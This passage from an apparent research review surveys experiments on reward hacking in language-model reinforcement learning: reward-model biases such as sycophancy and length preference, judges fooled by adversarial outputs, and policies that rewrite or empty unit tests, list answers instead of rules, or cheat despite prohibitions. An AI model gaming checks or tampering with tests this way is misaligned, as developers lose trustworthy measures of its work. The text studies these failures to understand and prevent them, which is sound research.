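In the first round, true reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the instruction-tuned model, true reward no longer collapsed in round four, whichever data the proxy was trained on. Pooling the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained.

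Combining proxy reward models added little. With the smaller proxies, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly beat using only the latest one. By round four, taking the mean or minimum of the larger proxies' scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The starting policy made the largest difference. When training continued from the last policy on sampled preference data, true reward fell again in the second round and did not recover, and its mean never rose above zero in rounds three and four. When training restarted every round on the same kind of data, true reward improved each time, so the starting policy caused the failure, not the data. Starting from mixed weights gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most could not recover.

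| Comparisons used for the proxy | Each round starts from | True reward by round four |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds pooled | Instruction-tuned model | Highest, with slight overoptimisation |
| Sample of all rounds | Instruction-tuned model | Clearly better than in round one, but below pooling |
| Latest round only | Instruction-tuned model | About the same as sampling, or slightly lower |
| Sample of all rounds | Last round's policy | At or below zero |

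### What to refresh and what to carry over

Whether four rounds of training corrected the policy or left it damaged depended on what was carried from one round to the next, so repetition does not always make reward hacking worse. Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds helped because they record errors in the earlier proxies. Starting each round from the previous policy preserved the damage those errors had caused.

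The reason new comparisons failed to repair a damaged policy is less obvious, since the gold model could presumably identify its responses as bad. Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy, meaning that after long optimisation the policy gives nearly the same response every time. If none of those responses are good, further training has no good responses to reinforce.

Wolf and colleagues may have made this worse by the way they collected preferences. Both responses in a pair came from the same policy. If both contain the same flaw, the gold model's choice between them gives no information about that flaw, however heavily the gold model penalizes it. Comparing a new response with one from the instruction-tuned model would have exposed the flaw, but they didn't test this.

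Gao and colleagues predicted gains from this arrangement, in which each round starts where the last one stopped, but the gains are largest when each round is short enough to stop before true reward falls. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, well past the peak in the early rounds, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the prediction. Their KL penalty was too weak to prevent the decline, since a coefficient of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.02 from the reward for a move of 200 nats. Continuing from the last policy might work with early stopping, which Wolf and colleagues stress is important when the policy doesn't restart.

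The experiment has two other gaps. Every arrangement collected new labels in every round, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers keep the old reward model and continue training. It also measured only average reward. A fall in that average shows that the policy got worse, but not that any particular shortcut accumulated.

### Small models and a judge that is right by definition

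Each round had 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' proxies barely learned anything from fewer than about 2,000. The models and training differed, so that threshold may not apply here, but the first proxy was probably poor. Some of the improvement from pooling could therefore come from having more comparisons, 4,000 by round four. The larger number can't explain all of the improvement, because the arrangements that kept the number of comparisons constant also avoided the first round's collapse.

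The policy was also several times larger than its proxies. Developers often use reward models that are larger than the policy or similar in size. NVIDIA, for example, built its reward model on the policy's own checkpoint. Both studies suggest that the policy would have exploited larger proxies less. However, Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that can. An experiment with a 410-million-parameter model doesn't test that possibility either.

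A more basic limitation is that these experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If it scores longer answers higher, then longer answers count as better. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because they measure the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Wolf and colleagues' result therefore shows that new labels can correct a proxy's errors when the labels are right. How much of real training this covers depends on how often real judges have biases that new labels would repeat.

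### Biases that persist in reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in four strong, recent open reward models and an older one.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model should score both correct versions above the wrong one equally often. The older model favoured the padded version. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, but this produced the opposite bias, which can also be exploited. These models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

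All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an admission that the writer wasn't entirely sure, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. They also rated confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones, so training a policy against these models rewards it for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

To test for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's mistake, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the recent models did so in 58% of cases, only slightly less often than the older one.

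Rewards correlated with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. Each generation's responses often become preference data for the next reward model, which could then learn to favour the same style.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. This worked for length and uncertainty, with almost no loss of general accuracy. It failed for sycophancy because it also lowered the model's scores for answers that agreed with users who were right. They didn't train policies against these models, so their results show which shortcuts are available but not which ones a policy would learn.

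### When a language model marks against a checklist

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a general language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead of a single gold model. At regular checkpoints, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

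With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise on medical questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise is evidence of amplification within one run, but the policy may not have become better at fooling the judge. As a policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes will make up more of what the judge newly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run per setting.

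The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or for a claim that the response implied but never stated. A stronger judge of the same type would therefore make fewer of these errors, but not eliminate them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, which gave eight combinations of feature and dataset. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, beginning between step 68 and step 478. After training with the bonus for self-praise,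 the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus.

The bonus was the same size in every run, so the differences in timing suggest which shortcuts are easier to learn. During the first 60 steps, the researchers measured whether each feature appeared more often in responses that succeeded at the task. The two features most strongly associated with success took hold at steps 68 and 116, while the two most strongly associated with failure took until steps 460 and 478. This is probably because training reinforces whatever accompanies success, including features that didn't cause it. After a shortcut took hold, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how hard it was to produce. The required format spread most slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the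 other features. These patterns rest on six runs, but they separate how strongly a shortcut is associated with success from how easily the model can produce it, which most experiments mix together.

### Can new labels remove a bias that the judge shares?

Suppose the gold model gives a bonus $b$ to a feature with no real value, and the proxy in round $k$ adds its own error $e_k$. The feature's advantage in that round is $b + e_k$. New labels from the gold model can shrink $e_k$, but every new proxy still includes the same $b$. As before, whether the feature's growth compounds or resets depends on where each round starts. In both cases the gold score rises along with the proxy score, so the plots show no overoptimisation.

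*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, argues that a fixed bias in a judge only shifts its curve up or down, so it can't create or hide a growing gap between the two judges' scores. This holds if the bias adds the same amount to every score, but a preference for long or confident answers adds more as the policy produces more of them. If both judges have that preference to the same degree, both curves rise together and the gap does not grow.

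*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training policies against judges that had learned from a gold judge, including from its written reasoning. The policies scored well with the gold judge, but they did so by generating adversarial outputs that fooled it as well as the judges used in training. The outputs also worked on a public benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that they had a win rate of 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing section. The errors of judges without reasoning were easier to detect, because the gold judge did not share them. Collecting more labels from this gold judge would have rewarded the adversarial outputs again.

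Sometimes the bias comes from the instructions given to the judge rather than from the judge itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel's models rated the trained policy higher on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models rated the untrained one higher on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise, and about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including things. New labels from these models would have helped here if the developers had collected them without the rubric.

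Rephrasing the question may not be enough to correct a bias like sycophancy. The correction has to come from a source that doesn't share the bias, such as an expert who knows the answer or a check against facts. Human labels don't guarantee this, since people also preferred the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. An experiment could test the need for an independent source by repeating Wolf and colleagues' four rounds with a bonus for some feature planted in the gold model, as Wang, Hao and colleagues planted one in their judge. The unmodified model's score would be recorded separately. In some runs, the unmodified model could also supply a small share of each round's labels, to find out how many independent labels it takes to stop the rewarded feature from growing.

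## Experiments with known loopholes in language model training

Researchers can measure true reward more reliably on programs and logic puzzles than with a gold model, because they can write a thorough check and leave it out of training. In most of the experiments below, they run RLVR with a verifier that has a known loophole, and count how many rollouts at each step pass by solving the task, pass by using the loophole, or fail.

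*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 such runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the model could supply the tests its own program had to pass. In the other 20, a program could earn full reward by getting only the examples in the problem statement right. In both cases, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check, so a shortcut earned as much reward as a correct solution.

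They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their count of hacking rollouts is slightly broader than the share of shortcuts defined earlier, because in the 305 runs it includes correct programs if the policy also wrote itself tests that were too weak.

### Does the starting rate predict the onset?

If training amplifies what a policy already does, a common shortcut should take over sooner than a rare one. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from Prime Intellect, a company that offers tools for training models, describes a simple test of this. The researchers had Llama-3.2-1B write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using one word, without telling it which. They did this for six words.

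| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling saved three to five steps, as we would expect if the word's odds grow by a constant factor per step. Rarer words took much longer, but even "Tuesday" reached a frequency of close to half by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a shortcut but doesn't prevent it.

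The lowest frequencies are estimated from very few examples. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared in one story out of 640, and its true frequency could be several times higher or lower. The conclusion also can't hold for arbitrarily rare shortcuts, because training can't reinforce a shortcut the policy never samples, and each run drew only 12,800 responses.

Deng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the starting rate is informative, but in their own runs that rate didn't determine the onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems.

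These results are compatible, because Prime Intellect changed only the word while Deng and colleagues changed the rest of the training recipe. A more common shortcut probably takes over sooner when everything else is the same. But a developer can't predict from the starting rate alone how soon a shortcut will take over under a new recipe.

### More rollouts, and easy problems first

Hacking began earlier when the number of rollouts per problem was raised from 16 to 32 or 64. If one rollout in 1,000 uses the loophole, a step with 16 problems has a 23% chance of containing at least one hack at 16 rollouts per problem, and a 64% chance at 64. The difference in onset may be smaller when measured in rollouts instead of steps, since a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16.

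Developers often order problems from easy to hard, and this also led the policy to start exploiting the loophole earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems late in training, when the policy produces few honest solutions that could earn reward without the loophole.

It would be expensive to train a model on every candidate recipe to find its onset, so they built a simulator. For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities $S_t$ of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of responses $B_t$ from these probabilities and updates them roughly as follows:

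$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, $\beta$ adds new ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the whole batch, so a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model on one recipe, then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%. The simulator also ranked the recipes in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For comparison, they estimated each median from five real runs of the same recipe and checked it against five others. The error was 23.5%, so chance has a large effect on the onset.

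The recipe with a lower learning rate makes the simulator's average error look better than it should. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on this recipe, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts, and the researchers record the last step as the onset in such cases. Over the other seven recipes, the simulator's average error was 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also designed problem orderings intended to delay hacking, chose four that performed well in the simulator, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orderings, and accuracy before it began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The baselines included the easy-first ordering, so the gain over a random order may be smaller. The delay helps a developer who stops training before hacking begins, but it does not remove the loophole.

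### When honest reward is scarce

When hacking starts also depends on how well the model can do the task without cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. They chose models from before RLVR became standard so that any hacking would come from the experiment's training. Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds.

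For about the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the tests but still failed, because the new tests contained real checks that the policy's program couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems without replacing the tests, with little success. It then went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that checked nothing. After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, these models solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, while models trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

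The last comparison is evidence that training selects among strategies as well as amplifying them. The same models could have learned to solve more problems honestly, but they learned to tamper instead.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest reward was scarce, and tested this in two ways. First, they trained the models on easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. Second, they limited how many correct rollouts per step could contribute to the update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models. The second test is especially useful because it reduces the reinforcement of honest solutions without changing the problems or the loophole.

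They also suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase helped the policy find a better way to hack. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose 60% of rollouts replace the tests and fail, 39.9% attempt the problem honestly and succeed one time in five, and 0.1% replace the tests with ones that check nothing, which always works. Under the natural-gradient rule from earlier, each behaviour's share is proportional to its starting share times $e^{rt}$, where $r$ is its average reward (0, 0.2 or 1) and $t$ is training time in arbitrary units.

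| Time | Failed tampering | Honest attempts | Successful tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 2% | 12% | 86% |

The combined rate of both kinds of tampering falls from 60% to 41% and then rises to 88%, even though the policy learns nothing from its honest attempts. If four in five honest attempts succeeded, successful tampering would take four times as long to catch up with them. Training could end before then, as may have happened with Phi-4-mini on the easier problems.

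Prime Intellect found a similar effect in a writing task with formal constraints, such as sentence length, and a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the policy had to meet every constraint at once, which it almost never did. It took over after 77 steps when the policy received partial credit for seven constraints and could improve gradually, and after 47 steps when there was only one easy constraint, which the policy always met. In the two faster cases, work on the constraints made almost no difference to the reward, so the hidden word determined most of each advantage. The post gives only one figure per setting, so some of these differences could be chance.

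The result with the easy constraint depends on "silver" earning a bonus on top of the task reward. In Wu and Tang's experiment, a correct program already earned the maximum reward, so a policy that solved every problem would have gained nothing by tampering.

Difficulty also affects models that have finished training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and tested five recent models. Most hacked more often as the games became harder.

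### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly. A model can therefore pass without any tampering by listing the eastbound trains, even though the list can't classify any other train.

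The researchers detect these lists by checking every answer on a copy of the problem with new names for all the trains and cars. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of the old names doesn't.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by a stricter verifier that used the renamed problems. With the ordinary verifier, both scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score on renamed problems levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the flaw in the ordinary verifier caused the behaviour, though there was only one run with each verifier.

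The policy took 250 steps to exploit this shortcut, even though a list is easy to write and works on every problem. It probably produced such lists very rarely at first.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 problems to each of several released models. GPT-5 mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Across all models, more than nine in ten lists came from the harder half of the problems. Models that hadn't gone through RLVR produced none, although the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three Olmo models also produced none, despite going through RLVR. The third, which had more RLVR training than an otherwise similar model, produced 13. The smallest GPT-5 model produced nearly three quarters of all the lists.

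### Shortcuts that help or hurt the task

How far a shortcut spreads also depends on what else it makes the policy do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start and then reasoned normally. Accuracy rose but levelled off below what training with a correct verifier achieved. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code, made up the output, and ended with accuracy near zero.

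The researchers then repeated this with many three-token sequences in place of the word. For each, they measured how often it appeared before training and whether responses containing it were more accurate than average. Rewarding frequent sequences associated with wrong answers caused accuracy to collapse, while rare sequences associated with wrong answers disappeared. Rare sequences associated with correct answers became more common, because training reinforced the correct answers that contained them. This resembles the correctness-to-hack leakage in Moya and colleagues' growth condition.

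A difference in reward probably explains why some rare sequences disappeared in the arithmetic experiment, although Prime Intellect claims that rarity only delays a shortcut. Prime Intellect gave extra reward for the hidden word, so adding it always raised the score. In the arithmetic experiment, a correct answer earned full reward without the chosen sequence, so the sequence became less useful as the policy's arithmetic improved.

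A verifier's overall error rate was also a poor guide to the policy's final accuracy. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and the policy's accuracy levelled off. When the researchers halved the range to cover only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but the policy ended up less accurate. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy towards consistently over- or underestimating.

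### Loopholes that training did not find

Other researchers have struggled to produce reward hacking at all. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and each problem description contains hints that a model could use to work out the flaw. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one typical run, hacking grew about a fifth as fast as reward, and many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts at a solution whose bugs the tests missed.

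The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When instructed to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another, which would also explain why they were slow to learn it in reinforcement learning.

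But Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, and hacking did take over in many of their runs. Wu and Tang's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B models hacked on 79% and 75% of test problems after training. The loopholes may matter more here than the model family. In those two studies, one trick worked on every problem, so each success reinforced the same habit. EleutherAI's policies had to learn which of 26 exploits applied, and a success with one did little to reinforce the others.

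Other comparisons of model families also give mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the models knew about the loopholes only from documents in earlier training, the Olmo models learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning but the GPT-OSS models did not. This is surprising because EleutherAI had found GPT-OSS to be the family more inclined to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, got the largest GPT-OSS model and Kimi K2.5 to hack without planting knowledge of the loopholes. They used a varied set of environments and a curriculum that encouraged exploration.

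Models learned to hack much more reliably when the prompt described the loopholes. All four of Golechha and colleagues' models then learned to hack in most settings, even though the prompt asked them not to. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports the same for four other models. Prohibitions delayed and reduced their hacking but didn't prevent it.

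Accidental flaws may behave differently from planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 basic Python problems from MBPP, a public collection whose tests accept some wrong programs. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and half used a separate set with about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

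With the original tests, the share of wrongly accepted programs started at its long-run level and didn't grow over 400 steps. It didn't grow in two other model families either, and fell in one of them. On new problems, the two groups of runs finished 0.2 percentage points apart. Nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the others had real bugs, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Each of these wrong programs could pass the tests for only one problem, like the leap-year function that is wrong about 1900. Training could therefore reinforce a particular bug, but there was no general trick that could spread to other problems.

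### Which kinds of cheapness mattered

The first section listed four properties that can favor a shortcut: being already likely under the starting policy, simple to learn, short to carry out, or usable on many tasks. These experiments most directly support the role of likelihood. The frequency of Prime Intellect's hidden words affected how soon they took over, and Deng and colleagues' policies hacked earlier when they sampled more rollouts. A shortcut's starting frequency can also come from earlier fine-tuning, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026). The next section covers this kind of inheritance.

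Making a shortcut harder to find mostly delays when a model exploits it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a model on maths problems with a hint that gave away the answer, either directly or after one to three steps of reasoning. The model learned to exploit the direct hint within a few training steps and took longer with each added reasoning step, but it reached nearly full reward in every case.

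There is also fairly good evidence that the number of tasks a shortcut works on matters. In the *SimHack* runs with visible examples, most programs that passed only the examples were initially genuine but incorrect attempts. Programs that memorised the example answers were much rarer at first but came to dominate, probably because memorising works on every problem, while EleutherAI's 26 exploits and Zhang's accidental bugs did not. But none of these experiments varied only the number of tasks a shortcut works on, so other differences could be responsible.

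There is much less evidence that simplicity and shortness help a loophole spread. Helff and colleagues' lists were short and simple but took 250 steps to spread, and the hints that needed more reasoning were both harder to discover and longer to use. To separate ease of discovery from length, an experimenter could plant two loopholes that the starting policy uses equally often, one of which takes many more tokens to exploit.

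In Wu and Tang's experiments, the same loophole became more attractive when the policy received less reward for honest work. A shortcut can therefore become relatively more attractive during training even if the shortcut itself doesn't change.

Most of the models in these training experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether larger ones would hack more or less. Larger models solve more problems legitimately, which should leave less reward to gain from a loophole. But they are also better at searching for exploits within a rollout, so how often a shortcut appears before training may be a worse guide to its risk. Yudelson and Ivanov found that some large models do learn exploits through reinforcement learning alone, though they also report, second-hand, that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to do so.

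Timings measured with planted flaws are hard to apply elsewhere, because researchers usually choose loopholes that a small model can find and that earn reward every time. The flaws in Zhang's study were real, but they came from short exercises, and no single trick worked on all of them. Many current training environments are much larger programs, where a single unnoticed flaw could affect thousands of tasks.

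## Experiments on what one training stage passes to the next

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the shortcuts that a policy samples, and earlier training largely determines which ones it samples. Most experiments in the previous section took the starting model as given. Other researchers have also controlled the earlier stage, or compared a model before and after a stage, to find out where shortcuts come from and how far they spread.

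Saying that a shortcut spreads can mean several things. The shortcut can become more frequent on the task where the model learned it. The model can start taking shortcuts on tasks it never trained on. It can also start misbehaving in ways that earned no reward in training, such as sabotaging someone's code. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others, although discussions of reward hacking often treat them as a single effect.

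### Competing styles from pretraining

Pretraining data is usually secret or too large to search, so it is hard to tell whether a habit began there. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included up to three sets of worked maths problems, each in a recognisable style. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all share one name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions contain code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

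One of the 150-million-parameter models, trained on all three sets, was writing almost every solution in the TinyGSM style before RL had completed one pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. RL also standardized details that had no effect on the reward. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used two kinds of quotation mark around its comments before RL and only one afterward.

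The earlier theory suggests that a model should converge on its most common style if all styles earn equal reward, and in the long run on the most reliable one if they don't. The results only partly fit this theory. A small model pretrained with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 began with 62% of its solutions in that dataset's style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet it converged on the TinyGSM style. With eight passes, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM-style solutions were still more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its overall accuracy fell. A larger model pretrained on all three datasets converged on ordinary language, which was its least common style at the start and less accurate than the TinyGSM style.

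Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. A style that starts out less accurate can overtake another if it improves faster. This could explain why the larger model came to favor ordinary language, but not why the small model got worse, a result they describe as a failure of RL.

The reward in this experiment checked for the right answer, so none of this is reward hacking. RL selected among inherited behaviours, and in most runs it favoured the style that worked best. But it sometimes amplified a worse style, even without a loophole.

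Zhao and colleagues also tested passing on data instead of weights. In each round they sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining solutions. After three rounds the models had shifted only mildly towards one style and were less accurate than models trained with ordinary RL (below 45% in one case, compared with 60%).

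Zhao and colleagues think the shift was mild because each round restarted from the original model. The earlier calculation for filtered data suggests that restarting isn't enough by itself, since the data carries the previous policy's habits. Removing duplicates may also have limited the shift. If a habit produces the same solution 40 times, only one copy remains, so the next model trains on much less of it than the previous policy produced. Every round also used the same problems. An experiment that kept the duplicates could show how much the restart contributed.

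### A higher rate without a stronger preference

A behaviour can become more frequent without the policy becoming more likely to use it on any given problem. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) demonstrated this in *Select and Improve* with an artificial form of arithmetic, chosen so that the model couldn't rely on maths it had already learned. Some problems gave a starting number, and the model had to apply a series of operations to it. Others gave the result, and the model had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the result, which suits the second.

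The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions that used the two methods at random, then ran RL on longer problems. Within about 40 steps, the model had learned to work forwards on one kind of problem and backwards on the other. Its accuracy on the longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models fine-tuned on only one method reached 58% (forwards) and 51% (backwards), and never discovered the other method during RL.

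The researchers then changed the mix of training problems. When 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions used it, and when 75% did, about 75% used it. The model was matching the method to the problem, so a high share of forward-reasoning solutions does not by itself show that RL amplified forward reasoning.

The same thing could happen with shortcuts. Suppose a policy solves every easy problem honestly and cheats on every hard one. If developers raise the share of hard problems from 10% to 40%, the overall cheating rate quadruples, even though the policy hasn't changed. Developers who use harder problems in each new round could mistake this increase for accumulation. They can check by measuring the cheating rate separately for each kind of problem, or by testing every version of the model on the same problems.

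Krishnamurthy and colleagues used one small model, three runs per setting and an accurate reward. Their tasks also divided into two kinds more neatly than real tasks do. Their result is compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose training problems were all similar, so the policy could gain little by keeping more than one style.

### A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data

If RL rarely invents a method the model lacks, removing examples of cheating from the earlier data might keep cheating out of the policy. *Countdown-Code* tested this with a number game where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, so it can also pass by rewriting the test or changing the target. A separate check of the arithmetic, which training never used, measured the true reward.

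The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to prepare fine-tuning data. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it had sometimes rewritten the test when it couldn't find an answer, and these solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the filtered data, or roughly 190 examples.

The researchers then trained eight open models with RL, with and without fine-tuning on this data. Only two learned to cheat with RL alone. The results for five of the other six are below.

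| Model | Cheating after RL alone | Cheating after fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Near zero | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | Near zero | Over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Near zero | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Near zero | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero | Near zero |

Fine-tuning alone left the rate of cheating close to zero, so a test between the two stages could easily have missed the problem. The highest rates come from an evaluation that always took the model's most likely next token. With normal sampling, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 85% of the time.

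A few examples can matter this much because RL samples many responses. If the fine-tuned policy cheats at the rate found in its fine-tuning data, a batch of 32 problems with eight responses each should contain about three instances of cheating, which RL can reinforce from the first step.

To check that the examples caused the cheating, the researchers repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but left the examples out. Cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This is direct evidence that one stage supplied a shortcut that the next amplified.

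The researchers also varied the proportion of cheating examples, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest solutions in datasets of 2,000 with cheating ones. The models generally began cheating earlier when the proportion was higher. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at all three levels, even with only 100 cheating examples. In the main experiment it had stayed below 20% with almost twice as many cheating examples, probably because that dataset also contained far more honest solutions. Diluting the cheating examples may therefore protect some models, but it did not protect the two that reached 96%.

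The earlier stage may also determine which shortcut the model learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The models differ in size as well as training history, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts these results with those of Zhang, whose model inherited its bugs without amplifying them. The likely reason is again how widely a shortcut can be used, since rewriting the test works on every problem in the number game.

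### A cautious starting policy

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a cautious earlier stage makes later training less safe, although one might expect its caution to carry over. They first trained Qwen3-14B at three settings of $\beta$ with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version against the average score of three small reward models and used accuracy on maths problems as the true reward.

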